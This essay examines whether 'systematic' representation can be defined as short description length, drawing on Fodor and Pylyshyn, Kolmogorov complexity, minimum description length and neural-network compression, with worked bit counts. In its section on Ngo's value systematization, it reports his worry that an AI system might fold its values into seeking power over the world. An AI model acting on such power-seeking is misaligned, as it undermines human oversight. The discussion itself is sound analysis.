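# Short description length as a definition of systematic representation

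## What systematicity and description length mean

A system is systematic if it handles related cases with the same reusable parts and rules, so that understanding one case lets it handle the others. For example, anyone who can add 37 and 45 by carrying digits can also add 38 and 46 without learning that sum separately. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. Systematicity is an idea from philosophy and cognitive science, while description length comes from the mathematics of information. They are related because a few reusable rules take fewer bits to write down than a long list of separate cases. This connection motivates the proposal to define a systematic mind or neural network as one whose knowledge has a short description.

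If "systematic" just means "briefly describable", the claim that more capable neural networks are more systematic may be true by definition, in which case no experiment could count against it. Training sets a network's weights, the many adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on, so that the network predicts its data well. Good prediction, in the sense that training usually rewards, is mathematically the same thing as a short code for the data, so more capable networks, which predict better, also give shorter codes. Whether the claim really is true by definition depends on what is being described and on what stays fixed when comparing two networks.

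### Systematic minds

The debate over systematicity goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple connected units. They started from the fact that some abilities come together. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and no native speaker of English can say one but not the other. In logical notation, a mind that can represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) can also represent bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, state the link in both directions, so that a person has the first ability exactly to the extent that they have the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind whose abilities lack such links "punctate".

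Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a grammar with memorizing a phrase book. A traveller can memorize the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is learned separately. But if a grammar has a rule that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and it classes "John" and "the girl" as noun phrases and "loves" as a transitive verb, then a learner who knows the grammar can form all four resulting sentences, including "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, must have parts that recur from one thought to the next. They preferred this argument to the older one from productivity, the ability to understand indefinitely many sentences, because it needs only two finite sentences and no assumption about infinite capacities.

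They also identified limits to systematicity. Vocabulary is learned item by item, as if from a phrase book, so knowing "cat" does not help a learner understand "deciduous conifer". Idioms are not systematic either, since "kicked" and "bucket" do not keep their usual meanings in "kicked the bucket". A real language therefore combines rules with lists, and any measure of systematicity should come in degrees.

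*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that recurring parts do not guarantee systematicity. A machine can build complex representations whose meanings follow from their parts and arrangement, and still be unable to form some rearrangements of those parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this in a footnote, but reply that symbolic systems are systematic "by default" because ruling out rearrangements takes extra rules. In a language with three names, a, b and c, and a three-place relation, the plain rule lets any name fill any slot. To block some permutations, a designer has to split the names into two classes and say which class may fill which slot, which makes the definition strictly more complex. This is an argument about description length, though they do not count bits.

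### Behaviour and what produces it

Behavioural systematicity is success on new combinations of familiar parts, and an examiner can establish it from a system's answers alone. Representational systematicity also requires that the system contain those parts and their roles, and use them to produce that success. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, criticise the machine-learning literature for repeatedly conflating the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but most of the benchmarks that cite them score outputs.

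A system's outputs can mislead us about whether its representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology, where researchers used a matching task to test whether animals grasp the relation "same" or "different". Some animals solved it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without reasoning about relations. A system can also have well-structured representations in one component but fail a test because a later component garbles them.

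Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the first possibility with an extreme case, a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four produces perfect behaviour and is probably the most efficient way to implement so small a language. But the list doesn't explain why speakers have all four sentences and never just three.

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) shows how to test for systematicity beyond a model's outputs. Cao and Wang trained small versions of T5, a language model from Google, to turn sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. The training data included passives and relative clauses, but never a passive sentence with a relative clause. The model got every held-out item right, including those with the new combination, so its behaviour on this task was systematic. Cao and Wang also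 found a signal in the network's internal activity that tied each name to its role, either doing the action or undergoing it. When they intervened on this signal while the model was writing its answer, the answer changed more than it did under matched control interventions. So the model represented the roles and used them, at least in this small artificial language.

The method was tested on 34 cases in which a signal was known not to drive the output. Assuming that the network used any signal that could be read from it produced 13 false positives, while the full procedure, with interventions and controls, produced one.

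*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) calls a domain "fully systematic" if a simple symbolic program would perform the task perfectly. Most natural language tasks are only partly systematic by that standard, because they mix rules with fuzzy statistical judgement. The definition needs a precise measure of simplicity, and the length of the program provides one.

### Counting the bits

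The most general count is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) introduces as the length of the shortest program that prints an object and then halts. In symbols,

K(x) = min { l(r) : U(r) = x },

where r is a program written in 0s and 1s, l(r) is its length in bits and U is a fixed universal computer. A conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y as input.

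Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 bits. One string repeats 0001, and a single line of code prints it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full. A third is random except that 0s are four times as common as 1s, and that bias alone shortens the description to roughly 7,200 bits. Short programs are associated with good predictions because a program that captures the pattern in the first 10,000 bits will also print the next ones if left running.

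Kolmogorov complexity has practical drawbacks. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, and the length of that program depends somewhat on the description language, which is the code or programming language used to write it. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* that the single number K(x) cannot separate intricate organization from noise. The coin tosses, for example, have high complexity but no structure.

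The two-part code does separate them. The statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed it in 1978 as the basis of the minimum description length principle, or MDL: among the hypotheses H that might explain data D, prefer the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H).

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term equals −log₂ P(D|H). Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to correct. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but writing down its coefficients takes as many bits as writing down the points. The total is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

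The number of bits needed to record an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An outcome given a probability of one half takes one bit, and an outcome given one eighth takes three. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace this to the Kraft inequality, a theorem about codes in which no code word is the beginning of another. If each code word of k bits is assigned the value 2⁻ᵏ, these values cannot sum to more than one, and the same limit applies to probabilities. Every way of predicting therefore corresponds to a code, and vice versa. The total length of the code equals the total log loss, the penalty that language models are trained to minimize.

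For neural networks the first term of the two-part code is a nuisance, because nobody knows a natural way to write down billions of weights briefly. The prequential code avoids the problem by sending the data in sequence and encoding each item with a model trained on the items before it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. For labels y₁ to yₙ that belong to inputs x₁ to xₙ, the length is

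L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i−1 labelled examples. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe it as an exchange between a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both hold the inputs, the untrained network and the training recipe. Alice sends the first labels using the untrained network's guesses. Both then train on those labels and arrive at the same weights, and Alice uses the improved guesses to send the next batch. She never transmits a weight, yet Bob ends up with all the labels and can train the same final network.

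Grünwald and Roos mention a rule that estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one half, divided by the number of tosses so far plus one. If a coin lands heads four times in a row, the rule gives heads successive probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8. Encoding the tosses then takes 1, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.19 bits, or about 1.9 bits in total, instead of 4 bits at one per toss. The code length is the sum of the prediction errors, so a learner that picks up the pattern early produces a shorter code.

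Deep networks do very well by this measure. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), a prequential code compressed the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. That total implicitly includes the description length of the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates this part by plotting the loss on each new example as training data accumulates. The curve falls and then flattens, and the area between the curve and its final level is the estimate. Yang and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the regret, which is the prequential length minus the number of bits the fully trained network would have needed for the same labels.

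### A table of sums

A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Each sum lies between 0 and 198, so there are 199 possible values and each entry takes log₂ 199, or 7.64 bits. The whole table takes about 76,400 bits. A Python program that loops over both numbers and prints their sum takes some fifty characters, or around 400 bits. The program is short partly because Python has addition built in, but *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that description lengths in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

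The table is like the phrase book, in that someone can erase the entry for 37 + 45 without changing any other entry. The program has no line for 37 + 45, and changing the part that handles it also changes thousands of other sums. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed "storing all the pairs that define a function" as an inappropriate trick, and the bit count measures how much storage that trick needs.

A learner can also be partly systematic. One who has noticed only that order makes no difference can store 5,050 entries and use each off-diagonal one for both orders, which takes about 38,600 bits. This learner gets 45 + 37 from 37 + 45, and the description is about half as long as one that stores every sum separately.

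Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 sums are irregular, like idioms in a language. The program can stay the same if a list of corrections follows it. Each correction takes 13.3 bits to identify one of the 10,000 positions and another 7.64 bits to give the irregular value, so 100 exceptions add about 2,100 bits. (A code of the kind Grünwald and Roos describe, which sends the positions as a set and ignores their order, reduces this to about 1,600.) In the two-part code, L(H) is the length of the program and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. The total is still only about 2,500 bits, and with the plain list of corrections, the rule shortens the description until there are about 3,600 exceptions, more than a third of the table. Description length thus treats systematicity as a matter of degree, as a definition should, and measures both rules and exceptions in bits.

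| What someone writes down | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Full table of 10,000 sums | 76,400 |
| Half table, each entry read both ways | 38,600 |
| Addition program plus 100 listed exceptions | 2,500 |
| Addition program alone | 400 |

A rule that fits the observed data is also more likely to be right on unseen cases if its description is short. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so there are few short rules. If a rule is wrong on at least a tenth of the table, it agrees with n randomly drawn entries with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. The chance that any such rule of at most 400 bits agrees with all n entries is therefore at most 2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one in a thousand at about 2,700 draws. After that many draws, a short rule that fits them all is almost certainly right on most of the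 unchecked entries. For a description of 76,400 bits, the same guarantee requires about half a million draws, far more than the 10,000 entries in the table.

The example shows two limits to the match between brevity and systematicity. The first is size. For the sums of 0 and 1 alone, the table has four entries and takes about 6 bits, far less than any program, just as the list was shorter in the four-sentence language. A fifty-character Python program is about as long as the ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums. Beyond that size, the gap grows quickly. For numbers up to 999, the table needs about 11 million bits, while the program needs only two more characters than it did for single digits.

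The other limit is that the shortest representation, one that never varies, expresses nothing. A program that prints 0 ten thousand times is shorter than the one that adds, but nobody would say it understands arithmetic. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, where they define compositional representations, which are built from recombinable parts. Their measure is therefore a ratio, K(Z)/K(Z|W). K(Z) is the number of bits needed to describe the whole representation Z, and K(Z|W) is the number still needed given W, a set of "sentences" that spell out its parts. The ratio is high when a representation expresses a great deal and a simple rule leads from the parts to the whole. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and sentences three words long, an arbitrary mapping from sentences to representations needs a billion entries,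 while a rule that gives each word its own code and strings the codes together needs 1,000.

### What the description is a description of

Unlike in the addition example, it isn't clear what the bits are for in a trained network. Saying that a model "compresses" may therefore mean any of the following.

Description length may mean the length of a description of the data. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text given the tokens before it, and the data code length is the sum of the −log₂ probabilities. This length excludes the bits needed to send the model.

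The description may be of a set of labels, for someone who already has the network's representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) illustrates this with another Alice and Bob. Bob has the network's internal representation of every item. Alice has the representations and the labels, such as each word's part of speech, and sends Bob the labels in as few bits as she can. The label code length is short when the property is easy to read from the representations. For example, if a network that adds numbers represents the last digit of every sum in an easily readable form, Alice needs very few bits to tell Bob which sums are even.

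The description may instead be of the trained network. The model code length is then the number of bits needed to write down the network's weights, or to write down another network that performs equally well. Storing seven billion weights at 16 bits each, without compression, takes 112 billion bits, but a much shorter description may exist.

Yang and colleagues observe that research on compression in neural networks has developed along separate lines, some measuring weights and others representations, with little agreement on whether "compression" refers to one property or several. Different description lengths can move in opposite directions. A network with ten times the weights will usually encode the same text in fewer bits, but it takes ten times as many bits to store.

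## What follows from the definition alone

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) argues that intelligent agents tend to represent their beliefs and values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For beliefs, this is close to the claim that more capable models are more systematic. That claim has at least five meanings, depending on how capability and systematicity are measured, and it is true by definition under only one of them.

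### Ngo's argument and the replies

Ngo takes his clearest examples from the history of science. Physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviours as traits that increased genetic fitness. On a smaller scale, a spectator who learns the rules of an unfamiliar game can make sense of the moves. In each case, a few general statements replace many particular ones, as the addition program replaces the table.

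Value systematization is the same process applied to what an agent wants. New values have to preserve what the agent already cares about, just as new beliefs have to fit the data. Ngo calls this requirement on values conservatism. His main example of value systematization is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare but leads to some conclusions that most people find hard to accept. He worries that an AI system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiled resources might come to treat all of these as cases of gaining power over the world.

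Several features of training could push a network towards simplicity. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends to find simple solutions. Developers strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Ngo says the closest thing to an example in AI is grokking, in which a network that already fits its training examples keeps training for a long time and then starts getting new examples right.

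He also cautions that artificial networks are less limited by space and data than human brains, so they may have less need for simplicity. He doubts how much simpler the agent as a whole would become, because simpler values can require more complicated plans.

A commenter named Thane objected that Ngo assumes there is pressure to systematize values, when he needs to demonstrate it. People systematize their values mostly when they reason explicitly about moral philosophy, so the human example is weak evidence about what gradient descent does to a network. An agent that values X, Y and Z also gains nothing by caring about W instead, even if W is a simple principle that generates all three. It could use W for quick planning and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. A preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to override the values it simplifies, and Thane pointed out that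 "the simplest values are no values".

Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, and that a highly capable mind would probably notice such gaps and correct them. Another commenter asked why such a mind wouldn't just follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people often do. By the end of the exchange, Ngo claimed only that agents systematize their values insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as their picture of the world is incomplete and they want well-defined preferences across many situations. He thinks most agents do value simplicity strongly, but that is the point in dispute.

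One reply used OpenAI's GPT models as evidence. The early models could add some pairs of two-digit numbers, and GPT-3 could add them all. This is consistent with Ngo's account, but equally consistent with GPT-3 having memorized more sums. A table of the sums of all 8,100 pairs takes about 60,600 bits, which is negligible for GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights.

Defining capability as good prediction cannot settle the dispute about values, because log loss measures only a network's predictions. A definition might settle more about beliefs.

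### Five versions of the claim

Suppose that a network M has an average log loss of ℓ(M) bits per token on a text of N tokens. Its data code length is N × ℓ(M). If its model code length is L(M), the two-part code for the text has length

T(M) = L(M) + N × ℓ(M).

"More systematic" can refer to either term or to the total, and "more capable" need not refer to loss at all.

| "More capable" means | "More systematic" means | Does the claim follow? |
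|---|---|---|
| Lower loss | Shorter data code | Yes, by definition |
| Lower loss | Shorter two-part code | Nearly, with enough data |
| Lower loss | Shorter model code | No |
| Able to reach a lower loss with full training | Shorter model code at equal loss | No, it needs an experiment |
| Higher benchmark scores | Any of these code lengths | No, it needs an experiment |

If capability means low loss and systematicity means a short code for the data, then more capable networks are more systematic by definition. A network with a loss of 2.9 bits per token encodes a million tokens in 100,000 fewer bits than a network with a loss of 3.0. Loss and code length are the same measurement in different units, so no experiment could show one improving without the other.

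The identity holds only when both measurements use the same text. If capability is measured on novels and systematicity on computer code, the claim becomes a prediction that networks that compress one well also compress the other well, which could be false. Either way, the data code doesn't show how a network arrives at its predictions. For example, a lookup table and an addition program both have a data code of zero bits if they assign probability one to every correct sum.

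### Counting the model as well as the data

The two-part code also charges for the model. Network B has a shorter total code than network A when

N × [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] > L(B) − L(A).

The left side is the number of bits that B saves through better prediction, and it grows with the amount of data. The right side is the number of extra bits needed to describe B, which stays fixed. So if B predicts better at all, it has the shorter total once there is enough data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* reaches the same result for an idealized learner that always picks the model with the shortest expected total. With little data it tends to pick simple models, and with enough data it picks the most predictive one, however complex.

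How much data is enough depends on how many bits it takes to describe each parameter, or adjustable weight. At 1 bit per parameter, a network with 1 billion parameters takes 1 billion bits to describe. Over a text of 20 billion tokens, that is 0.05 bits per token. The network's total code is therefore shorter than that of a rival that takes no bits to describe if its loss is more than 0.05 bits per token lower. This threshold is about a third of one percent of the 15.6 bits per token needed when guessing evenly among 50,000 possible tokens.

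The same division gives the gain per token that pays for this network at other prices and on longer texts:

| Bits per parameter | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

At the right of the table, almost any improvement in prediction saves more bits than it takes to describe the model, so a more capable model nearly always gives a shorter two-part code. At the lower left, a more capable model can give a longer one. Suppose that a network with 2 billion parameters predicts the 20 billion tokens better than the 1-billion-parameter network by 0.1 bits per token, which saves 2 billion bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the extra billion parameters add 1 billion bits, so the larger network's code is 1 billion bits shorter. At 16 bits per parameter, they add 16 billion bits,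 so its code is 14 billion bits longer. Which network gives the shorter code therefore depends on how many bits each parameter needs, which has to be measured.

The near-identity also depends on whether data grow faster than models. In compute-optimal training, developers increase model size and data together to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. Suppose they keep to 20 tokens per parameter and each parameter takes 1 bit to encode. Every doubling of both then has to improve prediction by at least 0.025 bits per token, measured on the larger text, to offset the bits needed to encode the added parameters. Loss can't fall below zero, so the gains can't meet that threshold indefinitely. Eventually a doubling would lower the loss but lengthen the two-part code. For the near-identity to hold at every scale, the number of tokens per parameter has to rise or the number of bits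 per parameter has to fall.

### Counting only the model

If systematicity means having a short model code, a model with low loss isn't necessarily systematic, and in simple cases lowering the loss can lengthen the code. In the table of 10,000 sums with 100 irregular entries, a learner that knows only the rule gets 9,900 sums right and has a description of about 400 bits. A learner that also knows the exceptions gets all the sums right, but its description is about 2,500 bits.

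A general limit lies behind this example. A model and its corrections together describe the data D, and no description can be shorter than the shortest one. Apart from a constant c for the decoding program, this means that

L(M) ≥ K(D) − L(D|M) − c.

Once the two-part code is close to the shortest possible description, shortening the data part further must lengthen the model by about as much. The extreme case is random data, and Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts experiments from 2017 in which networks learned to match random labels perfectly. A network that matches 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 166,000 bits in its weights, since no rule generates the labels. Knowledge of the world also includes many arbitrary facts, such as names and dates. A model that learns a million more of these, at 20 bits each, needs about 20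 million more bits.

A learner can also become more capable as its description gets shorter, for example by replacing a partial table of sums with the rule for addition. Whether the model code grows or shrinks depends on whether the new ability comes from more stored cases or from a better rule, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

### Comparing networks at equal loss

A fairer comparison holds loss constant. If A and B have the same loss on the same text, the data terms cancel, and the difference between their two-part codes is L(A) − L(B). A researcher could stop training a large network when it reaches the final loss of a small one, then see which takes fewer bits to write down. Because the losses are equal, "more capable" would have to refer to something else, such as the loss that the large network would reach with further training.

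The definitions don't determine whether a larger network has a shorter description at equal loss. A large network might find a general rule that a small one doesn't have room to represent, which would give the large network the shorter description. But it might instead use the extra room to store cases one by one. This version of the claim can be tested, because finding that larger networks need more bits at equal loss would count against it.

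However, the comparison has to limit which networks can replace the one under study. If any network with the same loss is allowed, all networks with that loss have the same shortest replacement, so they get the same description length whatever their internal structure. In the same way, the 400-bit program could replace both the table and itself. A useful code has to start from the particular network, for example by removing or rounding its weights.

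### Measuring capability with benchmarks

Benchmark scores usually count correct answers, and this count can rank models differently from the loss. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each. One model gives the correct options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51, so it answers both questions correctly, with a data code of 1.94 bits. Another gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.49, so it answers only one correctly and gets half the score, but its data code is shorter, at 1.04 bits.

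Researchers have found that language models that compress text well also tend to score well on benchmarks, but this could have turned out otherwise. How benchmark scores relate to model code length is also an empirical question. However, if a benchmark consists of new combinations of familiar parts, a high score on it is behavioural systematicity, so the claim that models with higher scores are more systematic in that sense is true by definition.

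### The network that has learned nothing

A network that gives every token the same probability has a very short description, because one line of code reproduces it. If systematicity meant only having a short model code, this network would be about as systematic as a network can be. Thane's remark about values also applies to beliefs, in that having none is simplest.

This objection doesn't apply to the two-part code or to the comparison at equal loss. Under the two-part code, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, encoding a 20-billion-token text with the empty network takes 312 billion bits, which makes its total description far longer than that of any useful model. The empty network also can't match the loss of a trained network, so a comparison at equal loss excludes it.

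Elmoznino and colleagues answer it differently, by building expressiveness into the definition. Splitting their ratio, C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), into its costs shows how this works. Let S be the number of bits needed to describe the language of the "sentences" W and to write the sentences in it. Let R be the number needed to describe the rule that turns sentences into representations and to correct the rule's errors. Then K(Z) is S + R and K(Z|W) is R alone, so

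C(Z) = (S + R) / R = 1 + S/R.

The investigator can't choose convenient parts, because the sentences, language and rule all come from the shortest program that produces Z.

The empty network has a ratio near 1, the lowest possible value. Its representation never changes, so it needs almost no bits for sentences and S/R is close to zero. Suppose that a million representations correspond to three-word sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The sentences take about 30 million bits. A rule that gives each word a 100-bit code and strings the codes together without error takes about 100,000 bits, so the ratio is about 300. If every sentence instead has an unrelated 300-bit representation, the rule has to be a table of about 300 million bits, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

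In tests on artificial representations, Elmoznino and colleagues compared their ratio with topological similarity, a common measure of whether similar sentences have similar representations. Topological similarity was highest for a one-word vocabulary, which can't express anything. Their ratio rose as the vocabulary grew from one word, then fell once the vocabulary was large relative to the sentence length, because single words then expressed what combinations of words could have expressed.

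When the rule makes no errors, each new example adds bits for another sentence but none for the rule, so the ratio rises with sample size. Comparisons are therefore fair only between samples of similar size. The ratio also contains no term for loss. A network can have rich, orderly representations of properties that don't help it predict anything, so a link between this ratio and capability would be another empirical finding.

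### Shortcuts also compress

A short description can capture the wrong regularity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water, so the network can do well by using the background, but it will then misclassify a water bird on land.

The shortcut gives the shortest code only when there are few enough photographs. Suppose a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits per label to encode. A rule based on the bird's own features takes 10,000 bits and is right 99% of the time, which leaves 0.08 bits per label. The second rule saves 0.39 bits per photograph, so it makes up for its extra 9,000 bits after about 23,000 photographs. With fewer than that, the background rule gives the shorter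 total, and a learner that minimizes description length will choose it.

More data doesn't always favor the reliable rule. Suppose a third model also infers where each photograph was taken and uses the local mix of birds. It takes 100,000 bits to describe and is right 99.9% of the time. It has the shortest code after about 1.3 million photographs, but it may fail where the mix is different. The reliable rule therefore has the shortest code only between about 23,000 and 1.3 million photographs.

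*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests this pattern on handwritten digits. The digits' colour gave a simple but unreliable clue to the answer, while watermarks gave a predictive clue that took many bits to memorize. As the training data increased, the networks switched between kinds of feature in the same order as the best two-part codes did.

Freeborn considers compression necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding, partly because of shortcuts. A shortcut does compress, but it uses features that happen to go with the answer in the training data. Memorization fails because the description grows with the number of examples, so there is no real compression. Freeborn's account requires a system to contain an adequate internal model of its target, which tracks a property without memorizing it. The model must have stable links to the target, and the system must be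 able to use the model to derive predictions.

To exclude shortcuts, Freeborn adds a robustness test, which requires a system's prediction to stay about the same when irrelevant details change, such as the background of a photograph. He acknowledges that different details matter for different purposes, so someone has to specify which ones do. Freeborn says that shortcuts compress noise, but the link between water and water birds is a real regularity in the training photographs, and a code for those photographs should use it. The information that the background shouldn't matter therefore has to come from outside the code.

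A wider range of photographs would lengthen any description that relies on the shortcut, provided that it included enough water birds on land. But the definition would then depend on a choice of data that reflects what someone already knows about birds.

Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep networks often acquire real understanding, but as a patchwork of locally reliable rules rather than a few general principles. A flexible network has many possible patchwork solutions, and gradient descent often finds one first because it proceeds by small local improvements. Once the loss is low, ordinary training does little to reorganize the network. Freeborn borrows Ioannis Votsis's term "monstrous" for a theory in which evidence for one part does not support the others. The entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book also give no support to one another.

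The hypothesis rests on general arguments and four small case studies, and Freeborn doesn't claim that networks can never do better. But it shows that Ngo's conclusion doesn't follow from the pressure to predict well alone. According to Freeborn, unification usually also requires an additional pressure, such as weight decay, and a simple rule that the network can represent. Ngo also appeals to weight decay and to gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions. They disagree about how often these pressures are strong enough, which can't be settled from either definition.

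### Equal answers from different mechanisms

The addition table and the addition program give the same answers to all 10,000 questions. They have the same data code length and the same score on any test drawn from those questions. But an engineer could switch the program to addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, by adding a few characters, whereas the same change to the table would mean rewriting thousands of entries. The program can also compute 137 + 45, which has no entry in the table.

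A trained network can go through a similar change while its answers to the questions it was trained on stay almost the same. Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. He used 60% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest for a long time. Then its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect, while its accuracy on the training pairs barely changed.

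He then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the scores the network gave each possible answer. The scores were strongly concentrated in a few frequencies, as expected from a rule that depends only on the sum of the inputs. A table of unrelated entries would have spread across many. This is good evidence that the network had learned a compact rule, though it doesn't measure how many bits are needed to describe the weights.

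Description length would separate a rule from a table only if the code described the mechanism as implemented. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't do this, because a short program can print the whole addition table, which makes the table as simple as the program. A code that can only list entries gives the table its full length but can't express the rule. The difference in systematicity between the rule and the table therefore depends on what the description language can express and how much computation the receiver may use to decode a description.

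## How the description language and the computing budget change the answer

A well-known theorem suggests that the choice of description language hardly matters, but it gives little help with particular networks.

### The invariance theorem

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the theorem in the 1960s. It concerns universal languages, in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other language. For any two of them, U and V, there is a constant c such that every object x satisfies

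|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof. Someone who has only LISP, an older programming language, can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put it in front of the shortest Python program for an object. The result is a LISP program for the same object, longer than the Python program by the length of the interpreter. The same interpreter works for every object, so its length is the constant.

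The constant c in the invariance theorem is negligible for very long objects. But *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that c can be arbitrarily large in practice, and that the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence between two languages. Comparisons between objects are even less reliable, because a change of language can lengthen one description by c and shorten the other by c. The theorem therefore guarantees the order of two objects only if their description lengths differ by more than 2c.

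*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how the designer of a description language can make any chosen string simple by extending an existing language with one very short command that prints the string. A different tailor-made language would make a row of zeros more complex than any other string of the same length. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem for this reason.

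### Two ways to add

A reversal can occur without trickery, for example between two rules for combining whole numbers. The first is ordinary addition. The second writes both numbers in binary and adds each column without carrying, so 1 and 1 give 0. For 37 and 45, ordinary addition gives 82 and the carry-free rule gives 8.

Python has a one-character symbol for both ordinary addition and the carry-free rule. In a language that keeps Python's arithmetic but drops its operations on binary digits, ordinary addition is "a+b", but the carry-free rule has to split off the binary digits one at a time, which takes 43 characters in a compact version. In a language that keeps the binary operations but drops the arithmetic, the carry-free rule is "a^b", but ordinary addition needs a loop that works out the carries and puts them back in until none are left.

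| Operations in the language | Ordinary addition | Carry-free addition |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 3 characters | 43 characters |
| Binary digits only | 24 characters | 3 characters |

At 8 bits per character, ordinary addition is 320 bits shorter in one language and 168 bits longer in the other. Kolmogorov hoped that reasonable languages would differ by only hundreds of bits, but here a difference of that size changes which description is shorter.

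The reversal would change what a learner concludes. The two rules agree on every pair of numbers that have no binary 1 in the same column, such as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 8. A learner that has seen only such pairs and picks the shortest rule that fits them will answer 82 to 37 + 45 in one language and 8 in the other. The learner is systematic in either language, since it applies one rule to every pair.

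The theorem still holds. Either language can define its missing operation once, in a few hundred bits, and then use it thousands of times in a long program. Those few hundred bits matter here because we are comparing the rules themselves rather than long programs that use them.

### What serves as the language for a network

Trained networks have much longer descriptions than these rules, but the constant can be much larger too. Suppose a developer makes network A by lightly retraining a public network of seven billion weights, and trains network B, of the same size, from scratch. In a version of Python whose standard library includes the public network, describing A takes only enough bits to specify the changes, while describing B still takes the full 112 billion bits. The constant between this version and ordinary Python can be as large as the description of the public network.

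Most codes for networks aren't universal languages, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Suppose network A has 1,000 weights, each either 8 or −8, and network B has 1,000 weights spread evenly over 17 values between −0.5 and 0.5. One code lists the values in use and then records which of them each weight takes. Apart from the list, it needs 1 bit per weight for A and 4.1 for B. Another code assumes that weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With weights rounded to the nearest sixteenth, it needs 51.5 bits per weight for A and 5.4 for B. A is therefore simpler under the first code and B under the second. The difference between the two codes' lengths for the same network grows with the number of weights instead of staying below a constant.

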